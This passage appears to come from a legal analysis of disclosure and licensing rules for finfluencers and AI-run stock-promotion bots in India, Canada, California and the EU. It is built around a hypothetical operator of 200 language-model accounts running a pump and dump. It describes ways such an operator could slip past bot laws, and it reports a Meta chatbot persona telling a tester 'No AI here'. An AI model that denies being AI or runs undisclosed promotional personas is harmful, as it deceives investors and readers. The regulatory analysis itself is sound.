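Indian cases can involve much larger sums than British ones. In October 2023 SEBI ordered Mohammad Nasiruddin Ansari, whose "Baap of Chart" channel sold stock tips as education, to set aside about ₹17.2 crore (roughly $2 million) for refunds.

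Kapur and colleagues report that SEBI had flagged a total of 133,000 misleading or manipulative posts to social media platforms by 28 February 2026. The total doesn't show how many posts the platforms removed or how long removal took. SEBI doesn't regulate the platforms as market intermediaries. Indian technology law protects them from liability for users' posts if they meet certain due diligence obligations, which don't include vetting posts in advance. A pump and dump can be over in hours, so flagging a post may do little for people who have already bought.

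### India's duty to disclose the use of AI

SEBI also has an AI disclosure rule specific to finance. Under amendments to its regulations in December 2024 and guidelines in January 2025, registered investment advisers and research analysts must tell clients to what extent they use AI tools in their services. They are also solely responsible for the resulting advice and for the security of client data, however much they use the tools.

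The SEBI duty covers the use of AI in producing advice as well as in writing it up. If an analyst asks a model to choose five stocks from a list of five hundred and then writes the report by hand, the duty applies, but a rule that only required labels on AI-generated text would not. The broader scope seems right, because a client has more reason to care whether AI chose the stocks than whether it wrote the report.

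Asking about the extent of use is also better than asking a yes-or-no question. Most analysts probably use some AI, if only to summarise documents or correct grammar, so a bare statement that a firm uses AI would soon appear everywhere and would not help clients tell firms apart. In a good disclosure, a firm would say, for example, that a model screens the stocks and drafts the reports, and that an analyst checks the figures and makes the final recommendation. But extent has no natural unit, so a cautious lawyer will prefer "we may use AI tools to varying degrees in our research process", which is true of nearly any firm and gives the client almost no information. The warning in Andrew Left's reports that he might trade at any time had the same problem.

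The duty's main limitation is that advisers and analysts owe it only to clients, who have an agreement with a registered professional and can ask questions. It does not cover someone who sees a post about a small company while scrolling. The rule also applies only to registered people, so the disclosures come from authors SEBI can already identify and discipline, and not from someone running 200 anonymous accounts. If SEBI found that operator, it could bring more serious charges than failing to disclose the use of AI.

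The licence also covers an author's own trading. India's rules require research analysts to disclose their financial interests in the companies they cover, and have long barred individual analysts from trading a stock in the 30 days before and five days after publishing a report on it. A licensed analyst who sold into the demand created by his own report would break the trading ban, whatever he had disclosed. The ban protects readers better than the AI disclosure does, because scalping is profitable only if the author can trade.

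The part of the AI rule that assigns responsibility may matter more than the part that requires disclosure. If an agent invents a claim about a company, the registered analyst who deployed it is still responsible. US fraud law, by contrast, leaves room to argue over who "made" such a statement.

### When a Canadian creator must register

In December 2025 the CSA and CIRO published Staff Notice 31-369, *Guidance on the Application of Securities Legislation to Finfluencer Activity*. The CSA is the umbrella body of Canada's provincial and territorial securities regulators, and CIRO oversees investment dealers. The notice explains existing rules and creates no new ones. Under those rules, creators must register if they give investment advice or help people trade for a business purpose, unless an exemption applies.

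A creator can have a business purpose without a company or a full-time job. Regulators consider whether the activity is repeated, whether it brings in money and whether the creator solicits followers, according to NCFA's *CSA and CIRO Set Clear Rules for Finfluencers* (2025). Paid courses, subscription groups and affiliate arrangements often count as a business purpose. Advice includes an opinion on the merits of investing in a particular company, and even an emoji can amount to a recommendation. Writing "this is not advice" doesn't change that. A creator who connects paying followers' accounts so that they copy the creator's trades is helping people trade, even without placing any orders.

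In one of the notice's examples, a creator begins by teaching the basics of investing, which requires no registration. The creator then adds buy and sell signals to a paid course, which counts as advice. Later the creator charges to answer followers' personal questions, and must either register or stop.

Commentary that isn't tailored to anyone can fall under a general advice exemption, but only if the creator clearly discloses any financial or other interest in the securities discussed. The audience must be able to understand which security is involved, what the incentive is, who paid it and who received it, so "I may have a financial interest" is not enough. A disclosure that viewers have to look for probably doesn't meet the requirement.

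Canada thus lets people recommend securities in public without a licence only if they make disclosures. In version A, the operator's posts give everyone the same advice, so the operator might claim the exemption. The posts would then have to disclose the 500,000 shares, which the US touting law doesn't require. It is less clear that the operator would have to disclose the plan to sell half of them.

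The notice treats AI and digital avatars much as SEBI does. Anyone who uses AI to generate investment content is as responsible for it as if they had written it themselves. The law firm Cassels also highlights the notice's warning that finfluencers can join pump and dumps without realizing it. For example, a creator who repeats a rumour from a network of bots may be helping an operator they don't know.

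### How well human finfluencers comply

Human finfluencers, who have reputations to lose, often fail to make the disclosures these systems rely on. The CFA Institute's 2024 report *The Finfluencer Appeal* analysed 110 items of content on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands. It found some kind of disclosure in 53% of content containing a promotion, but in only 20% of content containing a recommendation.

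Only about 35 items contained a recommendation, and about seven of those carried a disclosure, so a few more or fewer would change the percentage noticeably. Still, the gap in disclosure between promotions and recommendations is large. Perhaps sponsored creators have learned to write "ad", while people who recommend a stock they own don't think they have anything to disclose.

The CFA Institute has also studied finfluencers in India twice. In its 2024 sample of 51, only 2% had registered with SEBI, and 33% gave explicit stock recommendations. Its *India's Finfluencer Challenge* (2026) reports that, of 48 finfluencers sampled between January and October 2025, three had registered and 16 gave explicit recommendations. At least 13 of those 16 were therefore recommending stocks without registration. The rise in registration from 2% to 6% is small in absolute terms, from one person to three.

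Disclosure may have improved more. In the first study, 63% failed to adequately disclose sponsorships or financial affiliations, while 37% in the second failed to adequately disclose conflicts of interest. The CFA Institute doesn't present this as progress, though, and the two categories may not match exactly.

Canadian regulators examined 87 finfluencers and nine issuers and repeatedly found undisclosed payments. One reason may be that disclosure reduces engagement, which is why a creator in another example from their notice hides a sponsorship behind a "show more" link. A creator who discloses properly can lose part of the audience to one who doesn't, and the chance of a fine several years later, like the £938 one of the British performers paid, won't do much to change that.

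Investors who follow finfluencers appear to do worse than other investors. In Canadian survey figures cited by NCFA, 35% of investors had made a financial decision based on finfluencer content. Those investors were 12.2 times more likely to report being scammed on social media and 2.3 times more likely to have suffered a significant investment loss. This doesn't prove that finfluencers caused the losses, because people who like risky investments may also like finfluencers.

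An experiment by the Ontario Securities Commission is better evidence that the posts affect what people buy. The commission gave 1,465 Canadians a simulated $10,000 to invest. Among those who saw finfluencer-style promotional posts, 38% bought the promoted asset, compared with 8% of the control group. People may be more careless with pretend money, but that would apply to both groups.

### Licensing an account with no visible human

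A licence needs a holder who can show competence, keep records and suffer if the regulator takes the licence away. Since a language model can't do this, its operator could register instead. Each automated account could then display the operator's registration number, as registered firms in India must already do. Numbers are easy to copy, so a platform or reader would have to check that the account belonged to the registered operator.

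Some of the official definitions of a finfluencer that IOSCO collected in its 2025 report fit automated authors badly. The Dutch regulator's definition covers natural persons who use their accounts to make statements about investing. French law covers people and companies that use their fame for paid promotion, but an automated account posing as an ordinary person has no fame to use. Italy's definition, which requires effective control over the creation, selection or organisation of the content, fits the operator of an unattended agent quite well. The British, Indian and Canadian rules avoid much of this difficulty because they depend mainly on what the author does.

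Finding the operator is harder. Everyone the FCA has convicted so far in the @holly_fxtrends case was a well-known performer, and reaching a sentence still took almost five years from the end of the alleged scheme. If a network is anonymous, the FCA may only be able to ask for its accounts to be removed, and the operator can use a language model to write replacements the same day. Regulators surveyed by IOSCO also raised concerns about promotion from abroad and about platforms that block illegal content only when asked.

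IOSCO reports one encouraging case from the Netherlands. After the Dutch regulator published guidance, a finfluencer who had worked under an alias disclosed his identity, presumably because he wanted to keep working legally. An operator posing as 200 independent investors has no such reason to come forward, because the operation depends on readers believing those investors exist.

Verifying advertisers doesn't solve this problem either. Platforms can ask buyers of financial adverts for proof of authorisation, but the 200 accounts in the invented example publish ordinary posts. To include them in such checks, a platform would have to decide which ordinary posts about stocks needed a licence.

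Regulators face a related question about chatbots that answer questions about money. Grice (2026) reports in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* that the FCA called on AI providers in October 2026 to do more to protect consumers who use chatbots for financial advice. The company behind a chatbot is usually easy to identify. The regulator has to decide whether the chatbot's answers amount to advice, which is easier than finding an anonymous promoter.

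### Licensing and ordinary discussion

Licensing also affects people who don't intend to manipulate anything. A real nurse may want to explain online why she bought shares in a hospital supplier. If she needs an authorised firm's approval first, she will probably say nothing, and other investors will lose an honest opinion from somebody who knows the products.

The British rule gives the nurse some cause for worry. It applies only to promotions in the course of business, which ought to exclude casual conversation. But Mondaq's *UK FCA guidance leaves little creative freedom for financial promotions online* reports that the FCA considers a person who posts to gain views, likes or a stronger personal brand likely to be acting in the course of business, even without direct payment. That could include many people who talk about stocks online and want more followers. The FCA's prosecutions have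 concerned high-risk trading schemes promoted to large audiences, so the nurse's practical risk is tiny. But she may not know that, and a criminal statute that relies on the regulator's good sense can discourage lawful speech even if nobody is prosecuted for it.

Amateur financial commentary has some value. Most of the regulators IOSCO surveyed thought finfluencers could help with investor education, and 45% of the content in the CFA Institute's five-country analysis gave general guidance. In India, the share of finfluencers who recommended stocks stayed at 33%, so there was no obvious retreat from stock recommendations. But most of the accounts in the later Indian study had more than a million followers. The rules are more likely to deter small accounts, and a study of popular finfluencers would miss their departure.

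The objection is strongest against a rule that requires permission for every recommendation, and much weaker against Canada's approach. An Ontario hobbyist with no business purpose doesn't have to register, and one who earns money from her commentary can recommend a stock to the general public without a licence if she clearly discloses that she owns it. She loses very little by disclosing this, but the operator of the 200 accounts would lose most of his buyers if he did the same.

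## California's bot disclosure law

Securities regulators mostly apply the same rules to a post whether a person or a bot wrote it, but California also has a law specifically about bots. California Legislature's *Bots* (2018), better known as SB 1001, took effect on 1 July 2019 and was the first law of its kind in the United States. It prohibits certain deceptive uses of bots, but an operator who discloses that the account is a bot isn't liable. Legislators were worried about deceptive selling and election interference, and the law fits stock promotion badly.

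### What SB 1001 prohibits

Under the statute, an automated online account is a bot if a person is responsible for none, or almost none, of what it does and posts. Running a bot is not illegal in itself, and neither is passing one off as human. An operator who uses a bot to communicate with someone in California breaks the law only if they intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. The deception must also be meant either to influence how somebody votes or to "incentivize" a commercial purchase or sale of goods or services.

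A disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot communicates with. A line in the account's profile might fail this test, because many people who see a post never open the profile. But the disclosure only has to reveal that the account is a bot, so the operator can leave out their name, their holdings and any payment.

The ban applies on any public-facing website or app, including a small stock forum. The statute's threshold of at least 10 million monthly US visitors or users is part of its definition of an "online platform", a term that matters only for a clause exempting platforms' service providers, such as web hosts. An early draft, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018), would have required platforms to let users report undisclosed bots, respond quickly, and send regular reports to the state's Attorney General,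 but the final law dropped these requirements.

### Applying the law to a stock post

The 200 accounts in the invented example are clearly bots, because a language model writes and publishes everything unattended. A scripted bot is a slightly less clear case, since a human may have written all thirty of its sentences. But Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) gives a spam Twitter account as an example of a bot, and a court would probably agree, because a narrower reading would have excluded most of the bots that existed in 2018.

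Someone who personally publishes posts that a model drafted isn't running an automated account, and the operator could exploit this. If each of the 200 accounts publishes five posts a day, the operator could glance at every post for five seconds before clicking "publish". That would take 83 minutes a day and let the operator argue that a person published every post. A judge might not accept such minimal involvement, but the statute doesn't specify how much is enough.

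A pump and dump easily meets the requirement of deception about content, because its posts contain false or exaggerated claims. Version A meets it less easily if every sentence about the company is accurate. A prosecutor could point to the personas, since a post by "a nurse from Ohio" who put her savings into the stock is false if there is no nurse. If the accounts only have human names and repeat accurate facts, the prosecutor would have to argue that the 200 accounts together give a false impression of widespread enthusiasm, even though no single post contains a lie. SB 1001 therefore works best against posts that fraud law already prohibits, and adds little against a scalper who tells the truth.

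A bigger obstacle is that a share or a crypto token may not be a "good or service", a phrase SB 1001 doesn't define. California's commercial code excludes investment securities from "goods" in its rules on sales. In *Fairbanks v. Superior Court* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that life insurance was neither a good nor a service under a consumer protection law that defined goods as tangible items. Neither definition governs SB 1001, and a judge could read it more broadly because its purpose is to prevent commercial deception. Still, few people would call a share a good, and legislators could have named securities if they had wanted to cover them.

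Paid trading courses, subscription chat groups and brokerage accounts are services, though. The law therefore covers a deceptive bot that advertises a $50-a-month stock-tip newsletter, but probably not one that only talks up a stock.

If shares count as goods or services, the bot's operator doesn't have to be the seller. The statute refers to "a purchase or sale" without saying whose, so it would cover unpaid praise from a shareholder's bot. It would also cover bots that spread false bad news for a short seller, since they encourage people to sell. A defence lawyer might argue that to "incentivize" a purchase means to offer a reward for it, but that reading would exempt most advertising.

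An operator who adds a prominent "automated account" label to every post on all 200 accounts complies with SB 1001. Readers then know that the nurse isn't real, but not who runs the accounts or owns the shares. The label wouldn't protect the operator from a securities fraud case, because SB 1001 adds to the duties in other laws.

### Who can enforce it

SB 1001 names no enforcer and sets no penalty. The Attorney General can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices, and seek up to $2,500 per violation, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019). If a court treated each of the 200 accounts as one violation, the maximum would be $500,000. If it counted each post, the maximum for the operator publishing a thousand posts a day would rise by as much as $2.5 million daily.

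AdExchanger's *California’s Anti-Bot Law Raises the Stakes for the Use of AI Influencers* claims that private citizens can sue under SB 1001, but nothing in the statute gives them that right. They might sue under the Unfair Competition Law instead, but only if they lost money or property, and they can generally recover only what the defendant took from them. People who bought shares on an exchange would struggle to show that their money went to the bot's operator rather than another seller.

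California's Unfair Competition Law may not cover stock trades. In *Bowen v. Ziasun Technologies* (2004), a California appeals court held that it doesn't apply to securities transactions. Other California decisions have allowed claims connected with securities trading, so the question isn't settled. Even a prosecutor who persuaded a judge that a share is a "good" under the bot disclosure law would still have to address *Bowen*. Most prosecutors would start with California's securities fraud law instead.

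There seem to have been no public enforcement actions under SB 1001 in more than seven years. AdExchanger reported a common view that the law was meant more as a policy statement than for active enforcement, partly because automated accounts are hard to tell from anonymous human ones. The law may still have had some effect. Prosecutors can send warning letters, settle before filing, or include a bot violation in a larger case that draws attention for other reasons. Some companies have probably labelled their customer service chatbots on a lawyer's advice. An anonymous stock promoter, with no known penalties as a deterrent, is much less likely to comply voluntarily.

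The state may become more active in enforcement. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, November 2025) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce California's newer AI laws.

### The attempt to broaden the law

AB 410, which Assembly member Lori Wilson introduced in February 2025, would have removed most of these obstacles. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025), anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed being a bot when it first communicated with a person, answered truthfully if asked, and didn't mislead people about its identity. These duties didn't depend on intent to deceive or on a commercial purpose, so it wouldn't have mattered whether a share is a good or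 whether everything the bot said about the company was accurate.

The duty to answer truthfully would have been useful because a suspicious follower might well ask the nurse from Ohio whether she is real. The committee cited tests by the magazine WIRED in which one of Meta's chatbot characters replied "No AI here" even though the app displayed a notice that AI generated the messages.

The Attorney General and local prosecutors could have sought a court order and $1,000 per violation. That is less than the $2,500 available under the Unfair Competition Law, but the violation would have been far easier to prove.

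The bill had gaps too. It covered only accounts that a reasonable person could mistake for a human and whose posts were substantially all produced by generative AI. A scripted bot with thirty human-written sentences would no longer have counted as a bot. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* also records that Wilson agreed to exempt bots with some form of human oversight, so an operator who spent 83 minutes a day clicking might still have avoided the requirement. It is also unclear when a public account "first communicates" with a reader its operator doesn't know about, so a cautious operator would have had to label every post.

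AB 410 passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 2 and the Senate Judiciary Committee by 13 to 0, with Microsoft in support. The Senate Appropriations Committee then held it on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Bots* (2025), and it went no further before the two-year session ended. The committee's *Bots* (2025) had warned that the new penalty might lead to lawsuits that nobody would otherwise file, at a staff cost of about $10,500 per court day. This warning implies that SB 1001 wasn't already producing many cases.

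The legislature doesn't appear to have passed a direct successor in 2026. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes narrower measures, including SB 1050, which requires advertisements to disclose that they prominently feature a "synthetic performer", an AI-generated human who isn't recognizable as a real person. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September (Law360, *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*). New York already had a similar law, though it excludes audio-only advertisements. These laws could apply to a paid video in which an invented analyst recommends a stock, but not to an ordinary text post, which has no performer.

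California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. Unlike SB 1001, it lets private individuals sue, according to National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026). Private suits can help enforce a law when the Attorney General is busy, but a plaintiff still has to find the defendant, which is much easier with a chatbot company than with an anonymous promoter.

Other states have focused on businesses that talk to customers. A 2025 Maine law prohibits using a chatbot in trade in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business discloses that it isn't. The law doesn't require intent to deceive, which makes it stricter than SB 1001. Utah requires a business to disclose that it is using generative AI if a consumer clearly asks during a transaction. Neither law fits a post written for the general public about another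 company.

### The AI Transparency Act

California's second disclosure law, the AI Transparency Act, puts duties on companies that make generative AI and on large platforms. The legislature passed it in 2024 as SB 942. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start until 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms from 1 January 2027, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). Less than two months after the Act took effect, another bill, SB 1000, rewrote much of it.

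The Act now applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. Until SB 1000, it applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that providers must, where technically feasible, add a hidden, machine-readable mark to the images, video and audio their systems create or alter. The mark must give the provider's name, the system and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free tool that checks content for the mark.

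Large platforms will have to detect this kind of data and show it to users, and may not strip it out. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation. The current text of the Act, published by CalMatters (2026), defines a large platform as one with more than two million monthly users, which includes the main social networks.

The duties in SB 942 apply only to images, video and audio, not to text. An early draft would also have required a detection tool for text, but the legislature dropped that requirement. The Act's definition of generative AI still includes systems that write text, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out. The European Union's marking duties, by contrast, cover text.

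The posts from the 200 accounts would therefore carry no mark, though their pictures might. If the operator used a compliant system to generate the nurse's face or a fake screenshot of a profitable trading account, a platform would have to tell users from 2027 that the image came from AI. This could expose careless operators, but a careful one can use a stolen photograph or a picture of a dog. The required mark also identifies the AI provider, not the customer, so it wouldn't show readers who ran the campaign.

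SB 1000 removed a duty to offer users a visible label for their AI-generated content. Its author, Senator Josh Becker, worried that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The same worry applies to bot labels. In its analysis of AB 410, the committee conceded that bad actors probably wouldn't disclose their bots, but expected labels on honest bots to make people more vigilant. Those labels might instead make people trust unlabelled accounts more, including all 200 of the operator's.

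### The free speech objection

A law that requires a bot label makes people say something they may not want to say. Financial interest justifies payment disclosure, but it can't always justify a bot label, because there may be no financial interest behind an unpaid bot.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made this objection in a letter about AB 410. It argued that a duty covering every bot, not only deceptive ones, serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment. It pointed out that some bots, such as a program that answers common questions with prewritten text, deliver human speech.

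The Assembly committee replied that software has no speech rights of its own, and that the connection to a human speaker weakens as the software acts more independently. It relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which she suggested that constitutional protection might weaken too. The committee also argued that a labeling requirement is a light burden, because a labeled bot can still discuss any subject. But it acknowledged that someone who carefully shapes a model's output to express their own views may be speaking through it, and that courts would have to decide case by case when that is true.

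On this reasoning, a scripted stock bot has a better claim to protection than an unattended agent, since a person wrote its sentences. An agent's operator could still argue that the agent's posts are the operator's own speech. That argument is risky for a stock promoter, who would then find it much harder to deny having "made" the agent's false statements in a fraud case.

Courts are more willing to let the government require disclosures in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed states to require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertisements to prevent deception. Version B, where the company pays for the posts, is close to ordinary advertising, unlike an investor's unpaid opinion. SB 1001 largely avoids the problem by covering only deception meant to influence a sale or a vote. These limits make it weak against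 stock promoters but easier to defend in court than AB 410 would have been.

California has had mixed results defending its recent laws in court. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked its law on election deepfakes, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (MultiState's *AI Policy Overview California*). Another court refused to block a law requiring AI companies to disclose what is in their training data, and the developer xAI has appealed (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). A bot-labeling requirement seems closer to the training-data law, because it adds a fact and doesn't stop anyone from publishing.

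Protecting anonymity is a harder problem. The Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and many people have good reasons to write about companies under a false name. A bot label doesn't reveal anyone's name, but whoever decides which unlabelled accounts are bots will sometimes accuse a human. The easiest way for that person to disprove the accusation is to show identification.

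SB 1001 limits the danger of false accusations by leaving enforcement to prosecutors, who need evidence to win a case. The early draft's reporting system would have made false accusations much more common, especially in discussions of stocks. Someone betting against a company could have reported everyone who praised it, and its shareholders could have reported its critics. An employee anonymously warning investors about her company's accounting might have had to choose between identifying herself and losing her account.

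## The European Union's two layers of disclosure

Unlike California's bot law, which lets an operator stay anonymous, EU law usually requires a person who publicly recommends a share to give a name. This duty comes from the Market Abuse Regulation, whose current rules on recommendations have applied since July 2016. These rules are the first layer of disclosure and cover identity and financial interests, but not the use of software. The second layer is Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires disclosure that a machine wrote certain texts or is taking part in a conversation, regardless of who profits from them.

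### What counts as an investment recommendation

Article 20 of the Market Abuse Regulation applies to people who produce or pass on recommendations about shares, bonds and other financial instruments traded on EU markets. They must take reasonable care to present the information objectively and disclose their interests, as the Swedish regulator Finansinspektionen explains in *Investment recommendations*.

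The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, interprets "recommendation" broadly. ESMA's *Warning For people posting Investment Recommendation on social media* (2024) says that any public message with an opinion about a share's future price may count, even in everyday language. In one example, the author tells readers to buy a stock because it will soon reach 32 euros. In another, which ESMA considers an indirect recommendation, the author only says he thinks he will buy some shares at four o'clock in a company that looks promising.

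The regulation's own text is more lenient toward amateurs. If producing recommendations isn't someone's main business, the rules apply only when that person directly proposes a particular investment decision. An operator could therefore tell a language model to avoid sentences like "Buy this before Friday" and write only ones like "My ward has switched to this company's pumps and everyone loves them", which arguably don't directly propose a decision. But the signs ESMA uses to identify a professional include the share of a person's activity that goes into recommendations, the revenue from it, and the total number of followers, so somebody who runs 200 accounts to sell shares might well count as one.

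### Names, interests and holdings

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/958* (2016) sets out the detailed rules. Every recommendation must clearly and prominently give the name and job title of everyone involved in producing it, and the name of any company they work for. The author must separate facts from opinions, label forecasts as forecasts, and indicate the main sources and the time of completion. If the regulator asks, the author must be able to substantiate the recommendation.

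The author must also disclose all relationships and circumstances that could reasonably be expected to impair the recommendation's objectivity, including the interests of close associates. The rule sets no minimum holding. If the company in the invented example traded on an EU market, the operator would have to disclose the 500,000 shares, and probably also the plan to sell half of them at $1.30, because a "circumstance" can be an intention as well as a holding. Andrew Left's warning that he might trade at any time would be hard to defend under this wording if he already knew that he would.

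Professionals and "experts" have to disclose more. They must disclose any net position above 0.5% of the company's share capital and say whether it is long or short. They must also say if the company owns more than 5% of their share capital, or if they have an agreement with it about producing the recommendation. The operator's 500,000 shares exceed the 0.5% threshold if the company has fewer than 100 million shares. An expert below the threshold still has the general duty to disclose interests.

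An expert is someone who repeatedly proposes investment decisions and either claims financial experience or gives readers reason to assume it. An operator can therefore take on extra duties by inventing a persona. A fictional retired fund manager who recommends a stock every week seems to meet this definition, but the fictional nurse from Ohio probably doesn't.

If the sources, the time or the details of a large position would take up disproportionate space in a short post, the author can say where readers can find them. The regulation makes no such allowance for the author's name or the general disclosure of interests, and ESMA warns that a link to a disclosure may not be enough. The name and interests can still fit in a short post. "Jane Smith, investor. I own 500,000 shares and plan to sell half." is 65 characters, less than a quarter of a 280-character post.

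People who pass on somebody else's recommendation must also disclose their identity and interests, so the operator couldn't publish one compliant post and use the other 199 accounts to spread it without disclosures. Under the same part of the regulation, a harmless news bot that summarises a bank's research note must identify the result as a summary, name the original, and show readers where to find the bank's own disclosures.

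The Market Abuse Regulation also treats a form of scalping as market manipulation. It prohibits taking a position, voicing an opinion in the media and profiting from the effect on the price, unless the author properly disclosed the conflict of interest at the same time. The ban covers version A even if every sentence about the company is accurate, the situation in which US fraud law is weakest. MiCA, the EU's crypto law, has a similar ban for tokens, most of which fall outside the Market Abuse Regulation.

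According to ESMA, the maximum fine for breaking the recommendation rules is €500,000 for a person and €1 million for a company. For manipulation, the maximums are €5 million and €15 million, and some countries also prosecute manipulation as a crime.

### ESMA's advice to finfluencers, and its silence on automated authors

ESMA's *Finfluencers* (2026), a factsheet, tells creators to disclose money, gifts and perks in plain words such as "Ad" or "Sponsored", rather than in tiny text or only in hashtags. They should also say if they already own what they are posting about or would benefit if others bought it. The factsheet adds that a disclaimer such as "This is not investment advice" won't protect them if the content is advice or a recommendation, and that personalised recommendations require a licence.

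This advice is broader than Section 17(b), the US touting rule, because it covers payments from anyone, including a shareholder who bought on the open market. It is also weaker, because it doesn't include disclosing the amount.

Neither the factsheet nor the earlier warning discusses recommendations that software produces. ESMA has addressed related subjects twice. ESMA (2025) warned investors who use AI tools for trading ideas that the tools may rely on outdated or incorrect information, and advised them to be wary of apps that claim to predict prices with high accuracy. In February 2026 it published a briefing on algorithmic trading, which *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* (Manta and Marinai) summarises. ESMA doesn't appear to have taken a position on who "produces" a recommendation that an agent writes unattended.

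The answer is probably the operator, because the regulation, like Section 17(b), puts its duties on people and companies. But the operator could comply fully without mentioning the model. Only professionals and experts have anything like a duty to disclose automation. They must summarise their valuation method and say where readers can find information about any proprietary model they used. The drafters presumably had valuation formulas in mind in 2016, but a firm whose own AI system sets its price targets might now have to describe that system.

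### When AI-written text needs a label

Article 50 divides its duties between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. An operator is normally a deployer. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so a real nurse can have a chatbot draft a post about her shares without labelling it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an activity that regularly brings in money is professional. An operator outside the EU also has to comply if they foresee that people in the EU will see the output.

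Deployers must label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group can read it, even behind a paywall, but not if only a small private chat group can. It informs the public if it communicates knowledge, opinions or facts. The Commission's list of public-interest matters includes economic and financial developments that may be a relevant subject of public debate. One example is a listed company's AI-altered report that contains information for investors.

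An AI-written post about Nvidia's earnings would therefore probably need a label. A post about an obscure maker of hospital pumps is less certain to need one, because the operator could argue that the company isn't a subject of public debate. Accepting that argument would be perverse, since manipulators prefer obscure companies. A post claiming a medical breakthrough would concern public health even if the company were obscure. A ticker symbol followed by a rocket emoji may convey too little information to need a label.

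Advertising creates another gap. According to the Commission, the duty does not cover text in a company's advertisement or product description unless it includes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. In version B, where the company pays for the posts, the operator could argue that they are the company's advertising and need no AI label. But the operator would then be admitting a commercial purpose, which EU consumer law generally prohibits hiding. The Market Abuse Regulation also requires disclosure of the arrangement with the company.

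The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) asks signatories to use a label showing the capital letters "AI" where readers will notice it without clicking, for example near the headline or at the top of the text. Signatories can use a free EU icon or design their own. According to the Code, the label is meant to tell people where content came from, not whether it is trustworthy.

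A scripted bot that posts thirty human-written sentences needs no label because no AI generated the text, but the sentences may need one if a language model wrote them. A picture of the nurse falls under the Act's separate rule on deep fakes, which the Commission interprets as covering realistic images of people who could plausibly exist. An AI-generated photo of an invented nurse would therefore need a label even if the post beneath it didn't.

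### The exception for human review

AI-generated text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission interprets both conditions strictly. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, which includes at least checking the facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by a second AI system isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the review.

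The operator who avoided California's bot law by looking at each of a thousand daily posts for five seconds would fail this test. If a proper check took five minutes, checking a thousand posts a day would take 83 hours, which would require more than ten full-time reviewers.

Somebody who occasionally publishes an AI-drafted post can easily meet the standard. For example, an analyst might ask a model for a first draft, check every figure against the company's accounts, and publish the result under her own name without an AI label. That seems right, because she has vouched for the text and readers know who is responsible if it is wrong.

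The second condition also makes the exception hard for anonymous accounts to use. The Commission says that the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should be publicly available and easy to find, so an author can omit the AI label only if that person is identified. For stock commentary this is a good exchange, because readers can learn more about possible motives from a name than from an AI label.

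The weakness is that a missing review can be hard to prove. The Code requires signatories that aren't media companies to describe how they organise their reviews, but not to record each one. An authority could easily show that nobody fact-checks a thousand posts a day, but it would have much more trouble showing that nobody checked five.

### Agents that talk to readers

A separate duty requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission lists social media bots as one example, and says that agents must disclose that they are AI and identify the person they are acting for.

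If the 200 accounts did this, each would name the operator, and readers could see that one person was behind all the apparent enthusiasts. But a court may reject the duty to name the operator, because Article 50 itself only requires that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The duty also depends on interaction, which the Commission describes as a two-way exchange. It covers an account that answers a follower's question about the stock, but may not cover one that publishes posts and ignores every reply. A covered account must also disclose that it is automated if someone asks. The Commission adds that a single notice at the start may not be enough in riskier settings, such as financial advice, where users may need regular reminders.

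This duty falls on providers, so if the operator rents a finished agent from a software company, that company has to build in the disclosure. Anyone who develops an agent and puts it into service under their own name is also a provider. Releasing the system as open source doesn't remove the duty.

### The 200-token limit

Article 50 also requires providers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Like the Chinese rules, the EU rules combine visible labels with hidden marks.

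Ordinary text in a social media post can't carry metadata, so the mark has to be a watermark in the words themselves. A common method slightly biases the model's word choices in a pattern that matching software can test for. The pattern is hard to distinguish from chance in a short text, which contains few word choices. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore require watermarks only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. They expect the threshold to fall as the methods improve.

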